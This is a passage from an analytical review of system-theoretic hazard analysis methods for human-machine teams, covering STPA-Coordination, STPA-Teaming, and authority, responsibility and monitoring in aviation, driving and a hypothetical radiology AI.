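Stensrud and colleagues sorted these problems under authority and role clarity, communication and feedback, and predictability and common understanding. They recommended an interface that shows more clearly each task's status and who may command what, along with more scenario-based training and stronger fail-safe modules. They also found that a hazard often involved several elements at once, so an analyst who works through the elements one by one may miss part of a problem. The radiologist's parting remark, for instance, involves both authority and common understanding, and a rule about who may order would leave the problem of common understanding unsolved.

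The study is less informative about whether the elements help analysts discover new problems. Observers had already noticed lost radio contact, flat batteries and mismatches between what operators wanted and what the drones did, and these observations prompted the analysis. Stensrud and colleagues therefore show that STPA-Coordination can describe and organise known problems. They say that it was more complete than ad hoc methods could be, but they did not run an ad hoc analysis for comparison.

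The paper also concludes that the resulting constraints and training directly improved predictability, clarity about authority, and the alignment of people with machines. The recommendations may well be good, but the study does not establish that they worked, because it doesn't say how many operators took part and reports no measurements of operators before and after the changes.

### How far "group decision-making" reaches

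The radiologist and the AI system have to reach a good verdict as well as avoid interfering with each other. Of the elements discussed here, group decision-making comes closest to addressing the quality of the verdict. If it led an analyst to examine how the two reach a verdict, it would be a considerable advance on ordinary STPA.

In a different version of their conversation, the two scans have the same slice thickness, but the radiologist misremembers and tells the system that the earlier one used thicker slices. The system withdraws its claim about growth without checking. They agree on a follow-up scan in three months, she signs the order, and a fast-growing cancer spreads before the scan.

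An analyst who checks whether the coordination elements were present will find little wrong. The two parties communicated, and both knew that she had the authority to sign. They meant the same thing by "follow-up", and each could predict what the other would do next. They had a way of deciding together and used it. Their common understanding extended to a false belief about the slices. By these tests, the pair coordinated as well as they did in the original conversation, where her objection was correct.

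A defender of the method can reasonably reply that group decision-making was present here but inadequate, and that a weak element is as much a cause for concern as a missing one. An analyst can write a loss scenario in which the system gives up a correct claim because of a false objection, and file it under group decision-making. But the analyst has to know beforehand what makes a group decision inadequate. They can't tell from the element's name that they should compare the objection with the scan, or ask whether the system would have given way to any objection at all.

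An analyst could learn more from the element by dividing a decision into proposing options, evaluating them and choosing one. In the radiology case, the analyst would then ask who suggested three months and whether anyone considered six weeks. The analyst would also ask whether the pair rejected the biopsy for a reason or just stopped discussing it once the growth claim had been dropped. These questions concern how the pair made the decision, not only whether they had a procedure for making it. The answers could reveal that the radiologist and the system never considered an option that would have saved the patient.

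Psychologists have studied group discussions more closely than this. In *Effective Coordination in Human Group Decision Making*, Kolbe, Strack and colleagues (2011) developed a detailed taxonomy for analysing how groups coordinate explicitly while they discuss a decision. A researcher could apply such a taxonomy to a transcript of the reading-room conversation. A hazard analyst working on a system that is not yet in use has no transcript, but could still write questions about the kinds of exchange that the design allows. Even a close study of coordination could miss a mistake about the slices, because a discussion can rest on one and still be orderly, with every option considered in turn.

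The Valkyrie findings are not a harder test of the element. The problems that Stensrud and colleagues discuss concern who was in command, what people noticed and what they expected the drones to do. None concerns a decision that an operator and a drone reached by exchanging reasons, which is unsurprising because the drones accept tasks and announce detections but do not argue. The researchers also list real-time task reassignment as a gap for future work, so the study provides little evidence about negotiated authority either.

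On this evidence, group decision-making is most useful for checking how a joint judgement is arranged, such as who takes part, how the parties reach a verdict and what they do if they cannot. It helps much less with the deliberation itself. To catch the mistake about the slices, the analyst would have to add their own question, such as whether the system checks an objection before it withdraws a claim.

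## Finding unsafe combinations of actions in a human-machine team

STPA-Coordination gives analysts more questions to ask about why an action is unsafe, but they still start from one controller's action at a time. When nobody orders a follow-up scan, two parties have failed to act, and either omission would be harmless if the other party had acted. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Kopeikin's MIT doctoral thesis, supervised by Leveson, therefore presents STPA-Teaming, a method in which analysts search for unsafe combinations of actions. The method keeps STPA's four steps but changes the last three. In step two analysts draw the team's interactions, in step three they list combinations of its members' actions, and in step four they look for causes in the teamwork as well as in each controller.

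### Describing the team

The method is based on a framework that Kopeikin and colleagues published in 2023. The framework describes the structure of an interaction between controllers along seven dimensions. The table shows these dimensions for the radiology case.

| Dimension | Possible values | Radiologist and AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Humans, machines, or both | Both |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer, or a mixture | A mixture, since the system needs her signature only by day |
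| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Connected by day, often disconnected at night |
| Information exchange | Active messages, passive observation, or none | Messages by day, with each predicting the other at night |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | Prescribed by the night rule, dynamic when either party reserves or hands back a case |
| Developmental origins | Designed together, or meeting in the field | Meeting in the field, if the hospital bought the system ready-made |
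| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | Cooperative |

The framework also has nine dynamics, which cover what the controllers do together and what can change while they work. Kopeikin and colleagues base them on three parts of STAMP (the control hierarchy, process models and safety constraints) and draw each as a small diagram. In words, with examples from the reading room, they are roughly these:

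- *Cognitive alignment* is the fit between the controllers' process models. It is missing if the radiologist thinks she has reserved a case and the system has no record of it.
- *Lateral coordination* means that controllers adjust their actions to each other directly. The radiologist says she is about to order a scan, so the system does not order one.
- *Mutually closing control loops* means that one controller supplies part of a loop that another needs. The radiologist orders a scan, and the system checks whether the patient came and tells her.
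- *Shared authority* means that more than one controller may give the same command, as when either party can close a case.
- *Transfer of authority* is the passing of a right to command from one controller to another. The system does this when it hands a case back.
- *Dynamic authority* means that what each controller may command changes during the work. The system gains the right to order scans when the night rule takes effect.
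- *Dynamic hierarchy* means that the controllers change places in the chain of command. The radiologist supervises the system by day, but would be below it if it could assign her cases at night.
- *Dynamic membership* means that controllers join or leave the team, as when a colleague takes over during the radiologist's holiday.
- *Dynamic connectivity* means that the links between controllers change. The system can reach the radiologist until she switches off her phone.

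Transfer of authority and dynamic authority are hard to separate, and Kopeikin and colleagues give them a single label in their general diagram of a team. A transfer seems to take place between two parties, while authority can also change at a set time. Negotiated authority could involve either. An analyst using these labels would record that the right to order had moved, but would have to note separately whether the radiologist and the system had agreed to the change.

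The general diagram also gives each controller a model of its collaborators, next to its model of the controlled process. In a standard control structure, an analyst can record that the radiologist believes the system rechecked its measurement, but has to remember to do so. The general diagram includes a place for that belief, which reminds the analyst to consider it.

### Sixteen combinations

Suppose the radiologist and the system can each give two commands, one to order a follow-up scan and one to close the case, which cancels any scan that has not yet taken place. Each party either gives or withholds each command, so there are four yes-or-no choices and 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With *n* controllers that can each give *m* commands, there are *nm* choices and 2ⁿᵐ combinations.

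Kopeikin and colleagues list the combinations one per row. The grid below arranges the same sixteen with the radiologist's actions down the side and the system's across the top. It covers the case where the spot is suspicious and the patient needs one follow-up scan.

| | System does neither | System orders | System closes | System orders and closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist does neither | Gap | Safe | Gap | Conflict |
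| Radiologist orders | Safe | Overlap | Conflict | Overlap and conflict |
| Radiologist closes | Gap | Conflict | Gap | Conflict |
| Radiologist orders and closes | Conflict | Overlap and conflict | Conflict | Overlap and conflict |

In a gap, nobody orders the scan. In an overlap, both parties order it, so the patient may be scanned twice. In a conflict, somebody orders the scan and somebody closes the case. Only two of the sixteen combinations are safe, those in which exactly one party orders the scan and neither closes the case.

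The gap in the top left corner best shows why the combinations are worth listing. The radiologist does nothing wrong by not ordering the scan if the system orders it, and vice versa. In ordinary STPA the analyst has to think of this combination unprompted, but in STPA-Teaming it is the first row of the list. Some other entries add little. For example, if the system orders a scan and then closes the case while the radiologist does nothing, the problem lies in one controller, and an ordinary analysis would find it.

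Each entry also needs a context and a hazard, as in ordinary STPA. In full, the first gap is that neither the radiologist nor the system orders a scan or closes the case when the spot may be malignant, so the patient goes without timely follow-up. If the spot is obviously an old scar, the same inaction is harmless, and the two combinations that were safe for a suspicious spot both send a healthy patient for a needless scan. The analyst therefore has to go through all sixteen combinations again for each context that matters.

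### Who acts first

The grid leaves out timing, so two actions occupy the same cell whichever comes first, even though their sequence can decide whether the combination is dangerous. Suppose that ordering a scan reopens a closed case. The patient then gets the scan if the radiologist orders it after the system closes the case, but not if she orders it before.

Kopeikin and colleagues use a separate list to cover STPA's errors of timing and duration. For two controllers and two commands, the analyst compares the start or end of one command with the start or end of the other. This gives four pairings, and either command can come first in each, so there are eight orderings.

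These orderings are most useful for actions that continue over time. Suppose the radiologist and the system each take charge of incoming cases for part of the day. If she ends her period at six and the system starts at eight, nobody is responsible for an urgent scan that arrives at seven. The ordering "the radiologist ends before the system starts" describes this gap. Starting the system at five would remove it, but both would be in charge for an hour and might order the same scan. The designer has to choose between the two risks, and a short overlap is probably better if each can see the other's orders.

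The orderings do not include how long a gap or overlap lasts, so the analyst has to add the duration to the context. A one-second gap between the radiologist and the system would hardly matter, but a two-hour gap could be dangerous for some patients.

### Keeping the list manageable

Sixteen combinations are easy to check by hand, but the number grows quickly. Adding an on-call doctor with the same two commands raises it to 2⁶ = 64. If all three can also reserve a case and hand one over, each has four commands and there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, before the analyst considers timing or different kinds of patient.

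Kopeikin uses an abstraction-based algorithm to control this growth and automate part of the work. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as enumerating, refining, pruning and prioritising sets of commands. Natasha Neogi, a NASA researcher, also co-authored the 2023 framework.

The radiology case can illustrate the principle. The analyst first ignores who does what and asks only whether anybody orders a scan and whether anybody closes the case. This reduces the sixteen combinations to four groups:

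- Nobody orders and nobody closes (one combination).
- Somebody closes and nobody orders (three combinations).
- Somebody orders and nobody closes (three combinations).
- Somebody orders and somebody closes (nine combinations).

For three controllers with four commands each, the same simplification reduces 4,096 combinations to sixteen groups.

Grouping can hide unsafe combinations. Neogi and colleagues make this point generally: refinement exposes unsafe combinations that abstraction would have removed. For a suspicious spot, an analyst might discard the group in which somebody orders and nobody closes because it looks safe, but one of its three combinations is the overlap in which both parties order a scan. If the analyst splits only this group back into its members, the list has six entries instead of sixteen and still includes the overlap.

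Deleting combinations because the rules forbid them is also risky. The system is not allowed to order a scan during the day without the radiologist's signature, but it could still do so if its clock were wrong or if the hospital's software enforced the signature only on some forms. An analyst who removed every daytime entry with an unsigned order would miss these cases. A combination is safe to remove when some mechanism actually prevents it, and the analysis then depends on that mechanism continuing to work.

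### From a combination to a requirement

In step four, the analyst works out how an unsafe combination could happen. Kopeikin and colleagues have the analyst reason about how each controller might come to act that way, identify causes inside the controllers, look for causes in their collaboration, and then consider any other causes. The analyst treats commands that go astray, faulty feedback and unexpected behaviour by the controlled process much as in ordinary STPA.

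Take the conflict in which the radiologist orders a scan that the patient needs and the system closes the case. Suppose she signs the order in the afternoon. That night, an old report arrives from another hospital about a different spot in the same lung, one that had not changed in five years. The system treats the two spots as the same and closes the case, which cancels the scan.

Her order was correct, so the analyst concentrates on why the system closed the case. The system matched the report to the wrong spot and therefore wrongly treated the suspicious spot as stable. An ordinary STPA could find this error, and the engineers would probably respond by improving the matching.

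The analyst then goes through the nine dynamics, and several of them suggest further causes:

- *Cognitive alignment.* The radiologist wanted the scan because of the spot's irregular edge, but the order form has no space for reasons. At night the system reads only the form and takes the scan to be a check on growth, which the old report seems to make unnecessary.
- *Shared authority.* Both parties can close a case, and no rule says whether one may cancel the other's order.
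- *Lateral coordination.* The system sends no message about the closure because the radiologist is off duty.
- *Mutually closing control loops.* The radiologist relies on the system to remind her when the scan is due. Closing the case also cancels the reminder, so she loses the signal that might have revealed the mistake.

In the last stage, the analyst might add that the hospital's scheduling software lists cancelled and completed scans together, so a clerk checking the list sees nothing unusual.

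Better matching would make this mistake rarer, but the system might still close a case for some other bad reason. A stronger requirement is that the system must not close a case while a scan ordered by the radiologist is outstanding. It must send her the new evidence and leave the scan booked until she decides. If she never sees the message, the worst result is a scan the patient may not have needed. Another requirement could be that every order names the finding the scan is meant to settle.

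Kopeikin's method also links such results to design decisions. In the radiology example, the relevant decision is to let both parties close cases. If the hospital later wants to let a second AI system close cases too, its engineers can look up the scenarios that depend on shared authority instead of repeating the whole analysis. He arranges these links in levels, from the system's purpose down to its construction, so that each level contains the reasons for the one below.

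### The aerospace interactions

The 101 aerospace interactions were classified to check whether real teams have the nine dynamics the method looks for, since the method is worth using only if they do. The systems in service included drone light shows and automatic ground-collision avoidance, while the planned ones included drone swarms and a ground station that would assist an airline pilot flying alone. In one interaction, the collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft coordinate so that their manoeuvres are compatible.

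According to Neogi and colleagues, the MIT researchers came across most of the systems while reviewing the literature on teaming. They found evidence that designers are planning systems with each of the nine dynamics. The sample supports this conclusion, because a few examples are enough to show that such plans exist.

It is much weaker evidence about how common the dynamics are, as Kopeikin and colleagues acknowledge. Papers about teaming are likely to describe complicated teamwork. The greater complexity of planned systems may also partly reflect the hopes of the people proposing them, who have not yet had to drop the features that turn out to be too difficult. When Kopeikin and colleagues compared planned and existing systems with human teams, the planned systems were more like human teams on some structural dimensions and the existing systems were on others.

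The classification does not test whether STPA-Teaming finds hazards. Even if authority often shifts in a cockpit, an analyst could still find every resulting hazard with ordinary STPA.

### The crewed-uncrewed aircraft case

Kopeikin's better evidence comes from applying STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft that work together. Neogi and colleagues describe the analysis as focusing on how a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft interact during shared mission tasks. Kopeikin reports that STPA-Teaming found causal factors that a past hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

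The value of this result depends on what the past analysis was. Kopeikin does not name it or give the number of new factors in his abstract, and neither do Neogi and colleagues in their account. There are two plausible candidates for the past analysis, both from the same research circle.

Judging by its subject, the likelier one is Robertson's *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (2019), an MIT master's thesis also supervised by Leveson. Robertson analysed an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force Research Laboratory hoped to develop as a wingman for fighter pilots. Robertson chose STPA because earlier analyses of such aircraft had concentrated on whether components were reliable.

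The other candidate is *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021). It is a less obvious match for a case about teaming because it concerns one person supervising several aircraft. Leveson was a co-author, and the lead author, Elias Johnson, is not the Johnson who developed STPA-Coordination.

The comparison was either with Robertson's analysis, by a different analyst with the same supervisor, or with the 2021 analysis, which was Kopeikin's own work. Neither would be an independent test, because Kopeikin invented the new method and reported the result in his own thesis. Besides, a second analyst who can read the first analysis will often find something new with any method, by starting where the first one stopped.

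Better questions about individual controllers could also explain part of the gain. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) lists both Robertson's and Kopeikin's theses among the trials of Thomas's procedure for building loss scenarios. If the earlier analysis was Robertson's, both analyses may have benefited from that procedure, and the teaming steps would be a more likely source of the new factors. If it was the 2021 analysis, Thomas's procedure may explain some of them.

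*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024), another MIT thesis under Leveson, applied ordinary STPA and its extension, STPA-Teaming, to a planned laser link between aircraft. The lasers need a clear line of sight and precise pointing, so the aircraft have to coordinate closely to keep the link. Bishop identified scenarios involving failed components, unsafe control by individual controllers, and flaws in coordination, and used them to develop recommendations. The thesis shows that someone other than the inventor can carry out STPA-Teaming, but it does not compare the results with another team's.

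Analysts still need skill to work out what could cause the combinations. Neogi and colleagues say that analysts can use heuristics to find new causal scenarios, but believe that a general template of the model's causal links would help a great deal. The enumeration gives good reason to expect that analysts will overlook fewer combinations. To get a clearer idea of how many more causes they find with the extension, and how many of those matter, researchers could give separate groups equal time to analyse the same unfamiliar system with and without it.

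### When both parties agree and are wrong

Suppose the radiologist and the system agree that the patient should have a scan in three months, but the cancer will have spread by then. She places the order, the system does not duplicate it, and nobody closes the case. In the grid, this is one of the two safe combinations, because their teamwork has produced no gap, overlap or conflict.

The analyst can correct this by adding "order a biopsy" to the commands. Two controllers with three commands each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In one of them, the radiologist orders a follow-up scan and nobody orders a biopsy, which is unsafe when the cancer is growing fast. STPA-Teaming can therefore record that the pair did the wrong thing. Ordinary STPA can also record this, by classifying the follow-up scan as too late.

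Neither entry shows much about the judgement behind the order. The radiologist would place the agreed order by day and the system might place it at night, so the same joint judgement would appear in two different cells. A verdict that the two reached by carefully comparing the scans also shares a cell with one they reached because the system deferred to the radiologist's confident mistake.

Step four is more useful because the analyst has to explain why each party thought three months was soon enough. The models of collaborators also help because they may show that each party relied on the other to check the growth rate.

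Cognitive alignment, which seems the most relevant dynamic, can mislead the analyst here. When the radiologist misremembers the thickness of the earlier slices and the system accepts her objection, their process models come to match, so an analyst looking for disagreement would find less after the mistake than before. A designer who regarded disagreement mainly as a hazard might require the two to agree before anyone places an order, which would increase the pressure to give way on whichever party was right. It might be safer to have each record a first reading before they talk, so that another doctor can later see what the conversation changed.

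The analysis needs a separate question about the exchange through which one party's error became the other's. A defender of the method could reply that each process model should match both the patient's condition and the other party's model. This is a sensible use of the term, since a process model is supposed to represent the process. But an analyst who checks each model against the patient is looking for errors inside two separate controllers, which an earlier stage of step four already covers.

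The analyst could also treat moves in the conversation as commands. If the radiologist and the system can each object to a claim, withdraw a claim, order a scan and close a case, there are four commands each and 2⁸ = 256 combinations. In one unsafe combination, the radiologist makes a false objection and the system withdraws its claim. Considering the order of the commands would also help, because the system might withdraw the claim before it has finished rechecking the measurement.

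This would bring the method much closer to shared deliberation, but it stretches the original idea. Controllers' commands were meant to act on a process they share, whereas an objection acts on the other party's beliefs. The analyst would also still have to think of the context "when the objection is false", because the method enumerates the actions but not the contexts. And the list records only whether somebody made an objection, not whether it is true, relevant, or strong enough to justify dropping the claim.

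## Representing who has authority and how it changes hands

With STPA-Teaming, an analyst can record that the right to order a scan has passed from the radiologist to the AI system. But an arrow from the system to the patient's care could also mean that the system is technically able to order a scan, that it is accountable for the result, or that its action determines whether the patient gets one. The analyst can draw a single arrow without specifying which of these are true, and often only some of them are.

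### Ability, authority, responsibility and control

Engineers who design cars that share the driving with a person have had to separate these meanings, because a car can change drivers at speed. They use four terms:

- *Ability* means having the skill and the means to do something, including enough time.
- *Authority* means being allowed to do it. Changing who is allowed to do it takes a further authority, which another party may hold.
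- *Responsibility* means having a duty to see that it goes well, and answering for it afterwards if it does not.
- *Control* means actually influencing what happens.

A driver who falls asleep keeps the authority to steer and the responsibility for where the car goes, but loses ability and control. Anti-lock brakes, by contrast, briefly take over authority for the braking while the driver stays responsible for the journey. They override the driver's input when the vehicle becomes unstable, as Monkhouse explains in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of York.

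A common design rule is that an agent should be responsible only for tasks it is allowed to do, and allowed to do only tasks it can do. Designers sometimes break this rule on purpose. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, let drivers override the automation even in emergencies too sudden for a person to handle, because the law required it. Inagaki and Sheridan question the principle behind such laws, that the human must have final authority over the automation. They argue that whether the principle is correct depends on the context, since people have limited capabilities and authority is tied to responsibility.

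### Arbitration between driver and automation

HAVEit represented control as a scale from manual driving to full automation. The scale showed which divisions of the work the driver and the automation could each handle, which of those the system allowed, which one was in use, and who could change it. In normal driving, the driver could choose more or less automation, but the automation could only suggest a change.

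The exceptions were fixed in advance. The automation could start handing control back to the driver if it met conditions it could not handle, or if the driver seemed drowsy or distracted. It could take more control to brake in an emergency, or when the driver ignored a series of alarms. If the driver did not take over in time, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

Handovers can fail when the driver and the automation disagree about who is driving. Either nobody steers properly because each thinks the other is in control, or both think they are in control and may work against each other. HAVEit therefore kept the automation driving until there was evidence that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel or force on a pedal. A hospital could use the same safeguard when the AI system hands back a case at night. The system would stay in charge of the case until the radiologist opened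 it, even if the message arrived while she was on holiday.

A more recent design, in *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation*, adds a mediator between the two. The mediator distributes authority according to the confidence in each party's measured ability to drive. For example, if a driver were looking at a phone while the automation had a clear view of the road, the mediator would probably leave more control with the automation.

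Measured ability is a reasonable basis for deciding who steers, because somebody has to steer now, but it is less useful for deciding who is right about a scan. A mediator might correctly find that the radiologist is usually better than the system at judging small spots, and give her the decision in a case where she has misremembered the slice thickness. It would do so without considering whether her objection was true.

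### Why a mismatch creates a monitoring task

*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) studies what happens when one agent has authority for a task and another is responsible for its outcome. The responsible agent then needs time and information to monitor the task, and may have to intervene. This monitoring and intervention is easy to miss because a list of who performs each task leaves it out.

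They define authority as a *requirement* to carry out a task, which is stronger than permission. The difference affects the night rule. If the rule only permits the AI system to order a follow-up, neither the system nor the radiologist breaks it by ordering nothing. If the rule requires the system to either order a follow-up or hand the case back, doing nothing is a violation that somebody can detect. An analyst who labels an arrow "authority" should say whether it means a permission or a requirement.

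Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with three flight crews and one air traffic controller. They divided the work into eight groups of tasks and tried five allocations of authority, ranging from all authority on the ground to all authority in the air. They paired each with the same five allocations of responsibility, making 25 arrangements. Authority and responsibility matched completely in five of these. In the other 20, the simulation added a monitoring action whenever one party carried out a task that another was responsible for.

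The total demands on each agent depended more on who was responsible than on who had authority. A controller who passes a task to a crew but remains responsible for it does less of the work but more monitoring. In one arrangement, the controller had three bursts of heavy monitoring, one of which began just as a two-minute peak in ordinary work was ending.

The simulation could not test whether mismatches lead people to monitor, because its rules added the monitoring automatically. The researchers also designed the simulated crews and controller never to make mistakes or respond late, so that any overload would come from the division of work rather than poor performance. The results are therefore best read as estimates of how much monitoring an arrangement requires, and when.

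Aviation law makes these mismatches hard to avoid. Amy Pritchett, one of the three researchers, told a conference that US rules hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight no matter how much automation is in use, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). Pilots can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but they cannot delegate responsibility. Under such rules, every task a pilot delegates to a machine creates a mismatch.

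### A weak battery in a delivery fleet

NASA funded three projects on new divisions of work between people and machines. MIT's project produced STPA-Teaming. Pritchett's group at Penn State worked on monitoring in another project, which Neogi and colleagues describe. The group simulated a day at a drone cookie-delivery service, with five electric vehicles flying 30 missions, or 60 flights. One vehicle had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

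The researchers compared basic, full and extended monitoring. They varied which agents had which information and when the monitoring took place, then measured correct detections and false alarms. No form was perfect, and accuracy varied significantly with the timing and the distribution of information. Monitoring also gave the agents more to do and required them to exchange more information.

A designer therefore cannot deal with a mismatch just by writing "the operator monitors" next to it. When agents were busy, they postponed monitoring until it was too late to help. Neogi and colleagues point out that delaying ordinary work has immediate consequences, whereas a missed check usually goes unnoticed if nothing is wrong. Airlines counter this by explicitly requiring crews to monitor, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need a similar requirement.

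They report no detection rates, so it is hard to tell how imperfect the monitoring was. A single kind of fault in one simulated delivery service is also weak evidence about rates elsewhere. The finding that accuracy depends on timing and information is more likely to apply elsewhere, because nobody can detect a weak battery from data they have not received.

Researchers disagree about how bad people are at monitoring. Pritchett told the conference that human operators are poor monitors, citing a 1951 report from the US National Research Council. Neogi and colleagues read what appears to be the same report more narrowly, as saying that people are poor *passive* monitors. If they are right, good design could help more. A radiologist who scrolls through a list of the system's orders may soon stop noticing errors, but might do better if she had to read some of the scans herself before seeing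 what the system had ordered.

### Contracts between a pilot and a copilot agent

The third project was more formal. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) modelled a human pilot and a software copilot as components with contracts. A contract is a guarantee about what a component will do if its inputs meet certain assumptions. The researchers, from Collins Aerospace and two universities, used a program to check whether the contracts together guarantee that the team behaves safely.

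In one of their scenarios, tall buildings make an aircraft's GPS unreliable. The copilot compares the GPS position with those from two other sensors, notices the discrepancy and warns the pilot, who agrees or disagrees. The contracts are roughly these:

- The copilot keeps using the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available.
- The pilot answers each warning by agreeing or disagreeing, one time step after it appears.

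From these and similar contracts, the program proved nine properties of the team. One expresses the pilot's final authority in a form that a machine can check: if the pilot disagrees with a warning about the sensor in use, the sensor does not change.

The proof shows only that the team has these properties if both parties keep their contracts. The researchers translated the copilot's software into another formal language, checked it there, and found that the copilot did not make sure a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it, although its contract required this. They also found a mistake in the human's contract, which had the pilot choosing a landing site one time step too late.

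Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that they cannot place requirements on a person in the same way. They treat the pilot's contract as a description of expected behaviour, which they can test in a simulator and partly enforce through the interface. For example, the display can grey out the button for aborting a landing when the aircraft is not landing.

For such a proof to hold, the designers must list the messages and possible replies in advance, set the time allowed for an answer, define when a sensor counts as unreliable, and say whose decision prevails. The model must also match the software. The contracts referred to a "recommended sensor", which the copilot's software did not include, so the researchers could check some requirements only in an approximate form.

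An analyst could write contracts for the reading room in the same way. The AI system guarantees that by morning it will either order a follow-up or return the case for every suspicious spot that the radiologist has not reserved. The radiologist guarantees that she will decide every reserved or returned case within two days. Together, these guarantees mean that no suspicious spot waits much longer than two days for a decision, but only if both parties have the same record of which cases are reserved. The contracts would not show whether the decisions were good.

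### When the pilot does not answer

The 2021 model assumed that the pilot always replies. A later study from the same project, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, removed that assumption. Two requirements then failed. One was simply that the pilot replies, so its failure was inevitable. The other was more informative, because it said that the aircraft may use an unreliable sensor only if at least one of three conditions holds:

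- The pilot disagreed that the sensor was unreliable.
- The sensor has only just become unreliable.
- No reliable alternative was available a moment earlier.

The program found a case with only two time steps in which all three conditions fail. The sensor in use is unreliable at both steps, a reliable one is available at the first step, and the pilot says nothing. Since the copilot may switch sensors only with the pilot's agreement, the aircraft keeps using the unreliable one. Neither party has made a wrong decision, because the pilot has not decided anything and the copilot may not decide alone.

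Ganeriwala and colleagues also describe a version in which the copilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds, the error is within a set safety threshold, and a reliable alternative is available. This closely resembles the hospital's night rule, since in both cases authority passes to the machine when time runs out. The pilot formally keeps final authority but has to use it within five seconds. Silence counts as permission whether the pilot is unconscious, busy with the landing or still thinking about the warning.

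Formal proofs also cannot reveal a dangerous scenario that the designers left out of the model. STPA+, Iowa State's contribution to the NASA programme, therefore uses a control structure to look for omissions before the proof begins. Its three methods cover wrongly defined safety constraints, process models with too few limits, and badly designed controllers.

### Hazard causes in shared driving

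Monkhouse also starts from STPA, but gives more attention to who is supposed to do what. Car makers have long relied on *controllability*, the chance that a driver can prevent harm when something goes wrong. Controllability becomes doubtful when the driver shares the work with automation or has stopped paying attention.

Her method starts with a model of the vehicle and a taxonomy of the competencies that driving requires. These range from strategic competencies through manoeuvring to direct control of the vehicle, and also include competencies needed before and after the drive. The analyst selects the competencies that a feature such as lane centring involves, and records whether the driver or the automation is responsible for each. The analyst then uses the vehicle model as the control structure in an adapted STPA, which includes focused questions to help find loss scenarios. The last part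 of the method is a pattern for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

An analyst using an ordinary control structure can easily start with the commands and miss that nobody is responsible for watching for roadworks. Starting with competencies reveals such a gap before the analyst adds any commands. The same approach would suit radiology, where the radiologist and the AI system might each leave the competency "compare with the earlier scan" to the other.

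Monkhouse evaluated the method through case studies of features at different levels of automation. She analysed driver assistance, partial automation and conditional automation herself, and worked on a highly automated system with engineers from Oxbotica, a self-driving software company. She concludes that the studies are a proof of concept, and that further work is needed to test whether engineers can use the method in product development.

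### The machine as the pilot's tool

Certification rules also contain a model of authority, though not as a diagram. US rules for large aircraft require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Other rules require designers to limit dangerous equipment failures and to provide alerts to the crew when they happen. Neogi and colleagues point out that all these rules implicitly assume the aircraft is a tool of the pilots, who are responsible for its safe operation.

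The assumption carries over into hazard analysis. When analysts assess a failure, they describe the crew's expected response and may count it as protection. This makes sense only if the pilot has the ability as well as the authority to respond. In an example from Neogi and colleagues, the flight control system of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, and it is unclear whether a pilot could do anything to recover. A pilot might also lack the time, situational awareness or practice to respond.

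After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, airworthiness authorities asked committees at SAE, a standards organisation, to improve how safety assessments treat human behaviour. Neogi and colleagues say the industry still has no well-established document on how to validate assumptions about the crew's response. In *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (2025), Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues call for research on the effects of new divisions of roles and on what makes communication between people and machines clear and timely.

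A hospital that calls its AI system "decision support" makes a similar assumption. This may be roughly true during the day, because no order goes out without the radiologist's signature. At night, the system places orders while she is asleep and has no way to use it as a tool.

### The night rule in four parts

Suppose the hospital holds the radiologist responsible for all her patients, but nobody can reach her at night. The table separates the four meanings that a single "order follow-up" arrow would merge.

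| | Day | Night, case not reserved | Night, case reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to order | Both | AI system | AI system |
| Allowed to order | Radiologist | AI system | Radiologist |
| Responsible for the outcome | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Actually in control | Radiologist, perhaps influenced by the system | AI system | Nobody until she returns |

The middle column contains the authority-responsibility mismatch. The radiologist is responsible for orders that she did not place and could not have stopped that night, so she has to check them in the morning. Checking late is acceptable for a scan booked three months ahead, because she can still cancel it. But she would need a list of all the scans the system had read, not just its orders, because the most dangerous cases may be those in which it ordered nothing.

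Checking also takes time. If the system reads forty scans overnight and the radiologist spends ten minutes on each, the review takes nearly seven hours, so there is little point in having the system work at night. If she spends one minute on each, she will probably miss errors that take a careful look to find. The hospital could instead make an on-call doctor responsible for night orders, but that doctor would have to do the same monitoring.

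The right-hand column has no such mismatch, because the radiologist is both responsible and allowed to order. But she is unable to order, so the case waits. This hardly matters for one night, but it could matter a great deal if she goes on leave without releasing the case. Her leaving transfers no rights, so a diagram that shows only authority would look the same before and after.

### Permitted outcomes and actual negotiation

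The night rule and the five-second rule both specify in advance who may act. Negotiation would also involve making a proposal, refusing it, overriding a refusal, and perhaps appealing an override.

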